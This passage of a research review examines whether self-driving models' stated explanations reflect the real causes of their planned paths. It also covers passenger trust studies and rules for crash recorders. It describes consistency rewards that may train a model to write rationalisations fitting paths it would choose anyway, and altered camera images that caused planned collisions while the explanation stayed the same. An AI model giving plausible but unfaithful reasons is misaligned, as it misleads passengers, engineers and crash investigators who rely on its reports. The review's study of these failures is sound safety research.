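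That would not explain why the path still didn't change when the researchers hid both the images and the past motion, which left the replacement text as the main guide to what the car should do. The text may never have reached Alpamayo's action expert. Reinserting the model's original text by the same method would not rule this out, because the path would stay the same whether or not the text got through. A better check would be to use the same method in a scene where another study had already shown that the text changes the path.

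## Rewarding explanations that match the action

RL can improve a model's driving without improving its explanations. Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo 1.5 with its pre-RL version on 200 recorded scenes. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each one fitted the scene in the camera image. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's, along the road and across it.

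The model trained with RL often planned more accurately than the version without it, even when its explanation was unchanged or worse. Its steering improved most reliably when its explanation also improved. When the two versions gave similar explanations, RL improved planning accuracy along the road by about the same amount whether or not those explanations fitted the scene.

Foutter and colleagues reasonably call this link between explanations and driving inconclusive. They sorted the 200 scenes into six categories, averaging about 33 each, and with so few scenes the win rate could easily be 40% or 60% by chance even if neither side was better. The annotator could also judge only whether an explanation was plausible. Still, the comparison gave the researchers a reason to reward the explanation directly instead of hoping it would improve along with the driving.

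### Five links from the scene to the path

Alpamayo-R1's consistency reward checks only whether the path matches the stated manoeuvre. Foutter and colleagues built a critic called Pinocchio, a second model that also examines the reasoning steps before the manoeuvre. Their driving model writes a scene description, a justification and a decision, then outputs a path for the next six seconds. Pinocchio estimates the probability that each of five links holds.

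| Link | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Scene to description | The description includes a cyclist who isn't there |
| Description to justification | The justification cites a red light, but the description has a green one |
| Justification to decision | The justification is a reason to yield, but the decision is to keep speed |
| Decision to path | The decision is to stop, but the path continues |
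| Justification to path | The justification calls for slowing down, but the path speeds up |

The last link closes a loophole. A decision such as "follow lead vehicle" fits many paths, including some that contradict the more specific justification.

The reward combines path accuracy with the critic's five probabilities, plus a term for correct format:

reward = −ADE + Σ log pᵢ + format

Because of the logarithm, one broken link outweighs several good ones. If Pinocchio gives four links a probability of 0.9 and the fifth 0.01, the sum is about −5.0, whereas five links at 0.5 each give a higher sum of about −3.5.

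To train the critic, Foutter and colleagues collected 40,000 examples in four equal groups. The first group contained explanations written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the second contained the driving model's output. In the third, software replaced one part of each example with the corresponding part from another drive. In the fourth, Gemini inserted a subtle contradiction. Gemini then labelled every link in every example, and the critic, a four-billion-parameter model, learned to reproduce those labels.

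On 100 examples, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which weights consistent and inconsistent examples equally, was 87% overall but 78% for the second link.

The labels for that second link also do not test whether the justification follows from the description. Gemini was instructed to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the written description, so a justification could pass even if it cited a pedestrian whom the description left out.

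### Results on German roads

Foutter and colleagues trained several versions of the driving model on recordings from the United States and tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The versions started from the same SFT model and differed only in their RL reward. In the table, the "judge" is a general vision-language model that grades each answer from 0 to 5 against a reference, much like Alpamayo-R1's reasoning reward. They used Gemini to determine whether each link held.

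| Training | ADE (metres) | All five links hold | Scene to description | Decision to path | Justification to path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.117 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Trajectory reward | 4.169 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Judge | 4.282 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio | 4.324 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Rewarding only the trajectory raised overall consistency by nearly 16 points. The descriptions hardly improved, so most of this gain probably came from changes in the trajectories. The SFT model had learned to write about what human drivers do, so a trajectory closer to the human driver's is more likely to match its text.

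Pinocchio raised consistency by another 18 points over the trajectory reward, but increased path error by 15.5 centimetres, or 3.7%. It beat the judge by only 3.9 points, and did so because its paths matched the text better, since the judge produced more accurate descriptions. Even with Pinocchio, nearly two answers in five had at least one broken link.

The lead over the judge is harder to interpret because Gemini wrote the explanations used in SFT, labelled the critic's training data and scored the final results. A model that learns to meet Gemini's standards will do well when Gemini grades it, even if people would see less improvement. Foutter and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with human ones before training but did not have people grade the finished models.

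### Two extra scenes

Consistent reasoning might matter most in rare situations. To test this, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add hazards such as fires, fallen cyclists and oncoming vehicles to images of 66 German scenes. They then used Gemini to judge whether each model's text identified the hazard, whether its path was a sensible response, and whether the text and path were consistent.

| Model | Text responds | Path responds | Text and path fit together |
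|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Judge | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trajectory reward | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The paper describes the result in the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5. But 7.6% of 66 scenes is five scenes, and Alpamayo's 4.6% is three (its percentages fit a total of 65). A difference of two scenes could easily be due to chance.

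The evidence is better for the path alone, where the model trained with Pinocchio responded in 21 scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in ten. But in at least nine of those 21 scenes, the text did not earn full marks for identifying the hazard and stating a suitable response. The model's path may therefore have been a response to something in the image that the model did not put into words. The comparison with Alpamayo is also uneven, because Alpamayo normally receives short videos from four cameras and the researchers edited a single forward image.

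### Consistent but still not the reason

Passing all five checks is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Foutter and colleagues prove the first half of this for a model in which each step depends only on the one before it:

scene → description → justification → decision → path

Such a model passes every check if the checks are perfect. But a model that plans its path without using its text can also pass. The car in the earlier example brakes because its speed was already falling, yet it passes every check because its text names a pedestrian who is in view.

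A consistency reward could even encourage such rationalisations. The model writes its text before its path, but the images and car motion it has already processed may largely determine that path. The model can then get the reward by learning to write text that fits the path it was going to produce anyway. A trajectory reward may make this more likely, because it keeps the path close to the human driver's and so makes the text easier to change than the path.

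Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that fully matches the action may still be a rationalisation. Ruling this out would require changing the text and measuring how the path changes, which they consider generally impractical as a training objective.

Two of their other baselines come close to such an objective. ADE-Swap rewards a model when its path is more probable after its own text than after text for a different manoeuvre. All five links held in 43.9% of its answers, hardly more than with the trajectory reward. ADE-Reason rewards text that makes the model's own path more probable than it is without text. All five links held in 25.0% of its answers, a lower share than for the model without RL. Text can apparently help predict a path without describing it well to a reader. The researchers didn't edit the text their trained models produced, so their results don't show which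 reward made the path depend most on the text.

There is some evidence that a consistency reward can change the path as well as the words. In the roadworks study by Jiang and colleagues, RL rewarded agreement between the path and the stated steering. It did not directly reward accuracy, yet path error fell by 3%. If the model had only rewritten its text to suit its old paths, path error would not have changed.

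High agreement after training with a consistency reward is weak evidence of anything beyond that agreement. *DriveMA* (2026) reports that such a reward raised agreement between stated decisions and paths from 88.5% to 98.8%, but the paper used the same measure of agreement as the reward.

A rationalisation can still help a passenger predict what the car will do. If the car reliably slows down after the model outputs "yield", the passenger can expect it to slow, whatever the actual cause. But an engineer trying to prevent another crash needs to know what caused the car's behaviour.

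### The same words for different paths

In *SAY THE SAME, ACT DIFFERENTLY*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected Alpamayo's explanations and planned paths for 1,181 recorded clips. They gave only the explanations to another language model, which had to predict whether the car would stop within 6.4 seconds. It was right for 84.3% of the clips. Always answering "no" would have been right for 75.5%, so the explanations carried some information about stopping, but not much.

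The 1,181 clips shared only 258 different explanations. In 36.9% of the clips, the car's explanation also appeared word for word in a clip with the opposite outcome (one car stopped and the other did not). The most common explanation, "Keep distance to the lead vehicle since it is directly ahead in our lane", accompanied 245 paths that covered between 10 and 208 metres, at average speeds of about 6 to 117 km/h.

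The explanation can still be true, because keeping a distance is sensible both in a traffic jam and on a motorway, and the right path depends on speeds and gaps that the sentence leaves out. But a consistency check would have to accept nearly all of these paths, including some that are wrong for their scene. Feng and colleagues also show that altered camera images can cause the model to plan a path that ends in a collision without changing the explanation. They conclude that a safety monitor must check the path itself.

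More specific text would make agreement stronger evidence that the explanation matches the action. For example, "Slow to 20 km/h and stay 15 metres behind the van" rules out far more paths than "keep distance".

### Training one scene with several decisions

In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) use more specific decisions and also train the model to plan a path that follows them. The model outputs a decision to stop, slow down, keep its speed or accelerate, along with a number such as the target speed. For comparison, the researchers tested MindDrive, an earlier model, and found that its stated speed decision contradicted its planned path in 83.5% of frames.

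MindDrive's decision selects one of seven candidate paths, but in 86% of frames all seven amounted to the same manoeuvre, so changing the decision changed very little. On recorded drives, when the decision and the path disagreed, the decision was wrong 71% of the time and the path 13%. Zhang and colleagues blame training that rewarded the path and neglected the words.

Like SimLingo's Action Dreaming, Zhang and colleagues' remedy pairs each scene with several paths so that the planner can't ignore the decision. They recalculate the recorded route for each of the other decisions. If the driver kept going at 10 metres per second, the software also produces a version that slows down and one that stops. It discards versions that would hit another road user or break a traffic rule.

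When the researchers forced a different decision on the trained model, its planned path changed to match in at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. This text intervention shows that the decision controls the path, which a high consistency score cannot show. The recalculated paths were the most important part of the training. Without them, disagreement between decision and path rose from 2% to 25%, and the score on the closed-loop Bench2Drive test fell from 76.5 to 73.6.

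The control has limits. The car's motion differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames, because the model replans constantly and may change its decision before the car has carried out a plan. A planner that follows its decisions also follows mistaken ones, a trade-off that Nguyen and colleagues found in Alpamayo 1.5. Commit2Drive tries to rule out unsafe decisions with facts from its own perception system, but this does not protect a pedestrian whom the system has missed. The method also covers only what the car will do, and the intervention does not test whether the reason given for a decision is the real one.

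### Questioning the first plan

An explanation could also correct a bad plan before the car acts on it. In *Counterfactual VLA*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained an NVIDIA model to write a first plan as a timed list of meta-actions. The model can then describe what would happen if it followed that plan, revise the list, and produce a path. In one published example, the model first planned to keep driving towards a crossing pedestrian, then revised the plan to slow down and wait.

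To find useful training examples, Peng and colleagues had an earlier model plan each scene twice, first from its own meta-actions and then from the correct ones, which software had derived from the recorded drive. They kept the scenes where the correct meta-actions gave a better path and the first plan's error exceeded half a metre. Qwen2.5-VL-72B then wrote a paragraph on what was wrong with the first plan and how to change it.

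The table gives errors in metres for models that did not receive the route.

| Model | minADE6 | Average error of six plans |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-actions only | 0.841 | 1.622 |
| Retrained on the selected scenes, without reasoning text | 0.791 | 1.504 |
| Trained with reasoning text, reasoning switched off | 0.790 | 1.489 |
| Reasons when it chooses to | 0.765 | 1.561 |
| Always reasons | 0.932 | 2.114 |
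| Given the correct meta-actions | 0.483 | 0.997 |

minADE6 improved from 0.841 to 0.765. About two thirds of that improvement came from extra training on difficult scenes, since the model retrained without reasoning text improved by that much. Training on the text added almost nothing when the model did not generate it while driving. In TacitVLA, by contrast, training on explanations alone was enough to improve driving.

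Writing the text reduced the error of the best of six plans by a further 2.5 centimetres but increased the average plan's error by 7 centimetres. The revisions may have made the six plans more varied, which improves the best one but doesn't help a car that has to pick one. A second round of training reduced the average error to 1.503 metres, level with the model that had no reasoning text.

Forcing the model to reason in every scene made it perform worse than the model it started from, probably because all its examples of reasoning began with a plan that needed fixing, so it learned to treat good plans as flawed too. When reasoning was optional, the model used it in only 15% of scenes, mostly hard ones.

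The last row of the table is the best evidence that the path depends on something the model writes. Supplying the correct meta-actions cut the error by more than 40%. These meta-actions come from the recorded drive, so they reveal part of the answer, but the planner could benefit only by using them. Peng and colleagues did not edit the reasoning paragraph in the same way, so it is less clear whether its content also matters or only the revised meta-actions do.

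Oh and Lee object to calling this counterfactual reasoning, because in the stricter sense a counterfactual concerns a past event that could have gone differently, while this model considers the effects of a plan it has yet to carry out. They also suggest that gains from such training may come from steering less. They tested models on OmniDrive, a different dataset with counterfactual explanations. In cases where the human driver moved at least 0.3 metres sideways, a model trained without the explanations planned such a movement 17.9% of the time, and one trained with them only 6.0%. Most of the recorded paths are straight, so a model that rarely steers can have a low average error without understanding more. Oh and Lee did not test the NVIDIA model, and in one of its published examples the revision adds a lane change, so their explanation may not apply to it.

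### Reasons taken from a planner's rules

In all this work except Commit2Drive, the training explanations were a language model's guesses at the cause. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, instead used three rule-based planners, whose reasons can be read directly. They ran the planners in simulation and recorded each one's calculations and path. One planner follows the car ahead, another adds rules for changing lanes, and the third proposes several paths, rejects unsafe ones and scores the rest.

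Software converts these records into text with four parts: the scene, the active constraint, the options considered and the decision. If the first planner slows because the gap to the next car is too small, the text gives that gap as the constraint. A short version gives the planner's decision at each step, and a detailed version adds how the planner filtered and rejected the alternatives. For each type of scenario, the researchers chose the planner that drove best in simulation as the teacher.

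Gao and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on 77,558 examples. The table shows its error over three seconds relative to the rule-based planner's path, and the share of its paths that missed by more than a set threshold.

| Training text | ADE, three cameras | Missed, three cameras | ADE, eight cameras | Missed, eight cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 m | 8.30% | 0.54 m | 10.13% |
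| Short | 0.28 m | 6.90% | 0.27 m | 6.50% |
| Detailed | 0.26 m | 6.40% | 0.26 m | 5.99% |

The short text provided at least 90% of the reduction in ADE, so describing the rejected alternatives added little. The choice of teacher mattered far more. With detailed text from the lane-changing planner alone, the three-camera model's ADE was 3.60 metres, because that planner handles turns and junctions badly, and text that accurately explains a poor decision still teaches poor driving.

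SimLingo's commentary also came from a rule-based driver's calculations, yet it made no measurable difference. This may be because SimLingo had far more training data, which could have made explanations unnecessary, or because its test was closed-loop, while Gao and colleagues compared planned paths with a reference. Gao and colleagues also did not test text of the same length with the wrong reasons, which would show whether the true reasons produced the gain.

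Gao and colleagues argue that their explanations are tied to the action by construction. This is true of the rule-based planner, whose calculations produced its path. But the network trained to imitate the planner receives images instead of the planner's internal data, and it could learn to produce the text and the path separately. Testing this would require changing the constraint in the trained model's text and checking whether the path changes too. The researchers have published their code, so others could run that test.

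## How people respond to wrong explanations from a self-driving car

Researchers can test an explanation by editing it or by erasing objects from the camera images, but a passenger can only compare it with the view through the windscreen. The passenger can notice a visible error, such as "braking for a cyclist" when the person crossing is on foot, but cannot tell when an explanation fits the scene yet played no part in the decision.

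Most experiments with passengers have tested visible errors. They show that wrong explanations make people trust a car less, even when it drives well.

### The same driving with different explanations

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (*What Did My Car Say?*, 2024) showed 232 people in the United States 10- to 30-second videos of simulated drives. The scenes ranged from parallel parking to a pedestrian jumping into the road. Each participant watched nine scenes three times each. Between viewings of the same scene, the car's driving stayed the same and only its explanation changed. The explanation appeared on the dashboard and played aloud.

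In one example, the car braked for a pedestrian, and the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave the wrong reason, naming a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. A third also gave the wrong action, "merging right". The table gives average ratings out of 10 and the share of answers in which participants would rely on the car instead of taking control.

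| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

When only the stated reason was wrong, people's confidence in the car's driving fell by about 1.5 points, although the driving had not changed. The drop surprised Kaufman and colleagues. Losing confidence is sensible if the explanation shows what the car perceived, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may misjudge the next pedestrian, but it is misplaced if the text has little influence on the driving.

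Confidence was also about half a point lower when the wrong explanation described an action that would have caused a crash than when it described a harmless one.

Kaufman and colleagues did not include a version without explanations, so their results do not show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. Participants also saw each scene with three conflicting explanations, which probably made the errors easier to notice than they would be on a single ride.

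### Vague explanations that hide mistakes

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, gave 39 people three rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality driving simulator. On one ride, the spoken explanations were deliberately vague, with "vehicle" used for anything from a bicycle to a van and "traffic sign" for a traffic light of any colour.

The other two rides had specific explanations. On the first, 1 of the 22 explanations was wrong, and on the second, 12 of 24 were. The errors included calling a pedestrian a cyclist and describing a green light as switched off. They never affected the driving. Participants rated their feelings on a seven-point scale and pressed a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

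| | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Felt anxious | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wanted to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

The safety ratings of 4.93 and 4.89 did not differ significantly, although the paper's abstract suggests that passengers felt safer with specific explanations when errors were rare. Anxiety rose by more than a point when half the explanations were wrong, which is the clearest result. The wish to take over did not differ significantly between the two rides with specific explanations.

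Passengers felt about as safe with vague explanations as with specific ones that were nearly always right. A company that wanted only to reassure its passengers could therefore make the text vaguer instead of improving the car's perception. Some participants objected to the vague explanations, and six found them unintelligible. Errors are similarly hard to spot in Alpamayo's stock sentence about keeping distance to the lead vehicle.

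Neither study tested hidden errors, but the way the researchers produced their explanations shows how easily passengers could miss them. Kaufman and colleagues wrote theirs themselves. Omeiza and colleagues used a separate model that predicts the car's action from a description of the scene, then edited the results. In both studies, an explanation therefore counted as "accurate" if it matched the scene, whether or not it gave the reason for the car's action.

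Passengers may miss visible errors too. Omeiza and colleagues expect passengers to do other things during a ride, and someone looking at a phone can hear "stopping for a cyclist" without checking whether there is one.

### Explanations from language models

Studies of text from language models have mainly measured whether people like or trust it. In *What's Happening* (2025), an interface that used a language model to explain a car's actions raised passengers' trust by more than 8% on average. In *UniDrive* (2026), 25 licensed drivers compared explanations of road hazards from two models and found *UniDrive*'s more trustworthy 82% of the time. Neither result shows whether the explanations people trusted were correct.

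*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether a language model's explanations lead people to trust its wrong answers. In the study, 125 people judged the model's answers to science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong, and most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves. A passenger who can't check why a car braked is in a similar position.

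The table shows how often participants accepted right and wrong answers. The last column follows from the published accuracy figures.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them. Their figures suggest a more favorable view of the traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only about two. Showing people arguments for and against an answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about six points, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so that drop could be due to chance.

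The closest evidence on how people respond to a hidden error comes from a study by Sharma and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues cite. People who saw an answer with a single explanation rated unfaithful and genuine explanations equally trustworthy.

### A safety driver deciding whether to brake

Suppose a test car follows a van towards a crossing at 30 km/h. The van slows, the car slows too, and the display shows "Yield to the pedestrian at the crossing." The safety driver sees the pedestrian and decides not to brake. But the car slowed only because the van did, and when the van turns off, the car accelerates towards the crossing. If the explanation delays the driver's reaction by one second, the car travels about eight metres further before the driver brakes.

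A visible error could instead act as a warning. In simulation, false text describing the road as clear made Alpamayo 1.5 hit pedestrians. A safety driver who saw that text with a pedestrian ahead would have had a reason to brake. But visible errors can prompt drivers to intervene even when the car is driving well. Kaufman and colleagues warn that people who lose trust because of a wrong explanation may take control at a bad moment and cause an accident.

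Research on automation failures suggests that drivers respond to problems they can perceive. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) found that drivers in a simulator monitored the car more as soon as a failure began. Their trust fell after the failure but later recovered fully. The study did not test explanations, but a plausible one could delay this extra monitoring by making a developing fault look like normal driving.

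Talking with the car may help. In a simulator study of 28 people, Vasquez, Negroni and colleagues (2026), in *ELI*, compared a spoken interface based on a language model with ordinary takeover requests. The car left its lane less often with the spoken interface, but drivers could also use it to propose or reject manoeuvres, so the improvement may not have come from the explanations.

### An engineer looking for a fault

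Developers such as NVIDIA promote explanation text partly as a tool for finding faults. Omeiza and colleagues argue that specific explanations could help developers improve a car's perception and help remote operators recognise when to take control.

Suppose an engineer finds 200 cases of unnecessary braking on one street, and the stated cause in most of the traces is a pedestrian on the pavement. The engineer retrains the model on more videos of pedestrians who stay on the pavement. If the car was actually braking for the shadow of a bridge, retraining may remove the pedestrians from the traces and make the logs look better, but the car may still brake just as often.

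The engineer could avoid this by erasing first the pedestrian and then the shadow from the recorded images, and checking which change stops the braking. Manalu and colleagues, who erased objects named in Alpamayo's traces, found that text and driving can diverge, so this test is worth doing before retraining even though it takes more work than reading the trace.

### An investigator after a crash

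Suppose a self-driving car enters a junction on a green light and hits a cyclist crossing against a red one. The last trace before the crash is "Proceed, the light is green", and the camera images show that it was. An investigator might conclude that the car was responding correctly to the signal.

But the car may have been following the vehicle ahead, and might also have entered the junction on a red light. If so, every car with the same software would have the same defect. The investigator could look for it by running that version of the model on the recorded images with the light changed to red. Without such a test, an accurate description of the light could lead the investigator to miss the defect.

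The investigator would also need to know when the model wrote the text and whether the planner received it. Lu and colleagues suggested that TacitVLA could write its explanation while the car was already carrying out the plan. Someone reading the crash log might then mistake that text for the reason for the plan.

### What cars have to record

A United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Vehicles must carry a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, which TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* compares to an aircraft's black box.

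UN guidance on these recorders covers time-stamped events such as automated driving switching on or off, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. During events such as collisions, the recorder also stores the vehicle's motion and sensor information. An April correction to the draft regulation requires camera images from seven seconds before such an event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Officials amended the recording specifications again before the June vote.

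These summaries do not mention reasoning traces. A recorder that stored only the data they list would show what the car did and what was around it, but not the model's stated reason. The full regulation or national law may still require recorders to store reasoning traces. Recording duties may also differ between countries, because one of the two UN texts, the global technical regulation, takes effect only in countries that adopt it into their own law.

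Event data recorders are an older type of recorder, and the regulation covering them in cars and vans, published on EUR-Lex, excludes the date and time of an event from the data it covers. If a manufacturer stored reasoning traces separately, an investigator would need another way to match them to the crash record.

Recorded images could be more useful than text for finding the cause of a crash. If a model uses two seconds of history, seven seconds of images would cover its visual input for decisions made in the last five seconds before the crash. An investigator could rerun those decisions if the recorder had saved images from the cameras the model uses, at the frame rate it uses, and the manufacturer had kept the same version of the model.

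CLEPA, which represents car-parts suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that retaining too much data would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle design. Explanation text would add little data. A 40-token trace takes up roughly 200 bytes, so ten traces a second would come to about 7 megabytes an hour. The images needed to check the traces would take up far more space.

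### Using the text as a hint

Even an unreliable explanation can help engineers find a fault if they treat it as a suggestion. Suppose ten objects in a scene could have caused the car to brake, and only one did. An engineer who erases them one at a time in random order needs 5.5 tests on average to find the cause. If the explanation names the right object 60% of the time and the engineer tests that object first, the average falls to three. The explanation saves time as long as it is right more often than a random guess. But an engineer who accepts it without testing will be wrong in 40% of cases.

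Some checks can rule out a stated cause without running the model again, though they cannot confirm one. If a trace gives a cyclist as the reason for braking, but the motion log shows that the car started to brake half a second before the cyclist came into view, the cyclist cannot be why the braking began. A sensor log can also show whether there was a cyclist.

Software could help test what caused a car's behaviour. Gyevnár, Lucas and Albrecht built AXIS, in which a language model uses a simulator to see what would happen if, for example, another vehicle were removed, and then explains what the car did. Across ten driving scenarios, this improved the explanations' rated correctness by at least 7.7% over the baselines. Another language model gave those ratings, so they do not show whether AXIS would help a person find the real cause of a fault.
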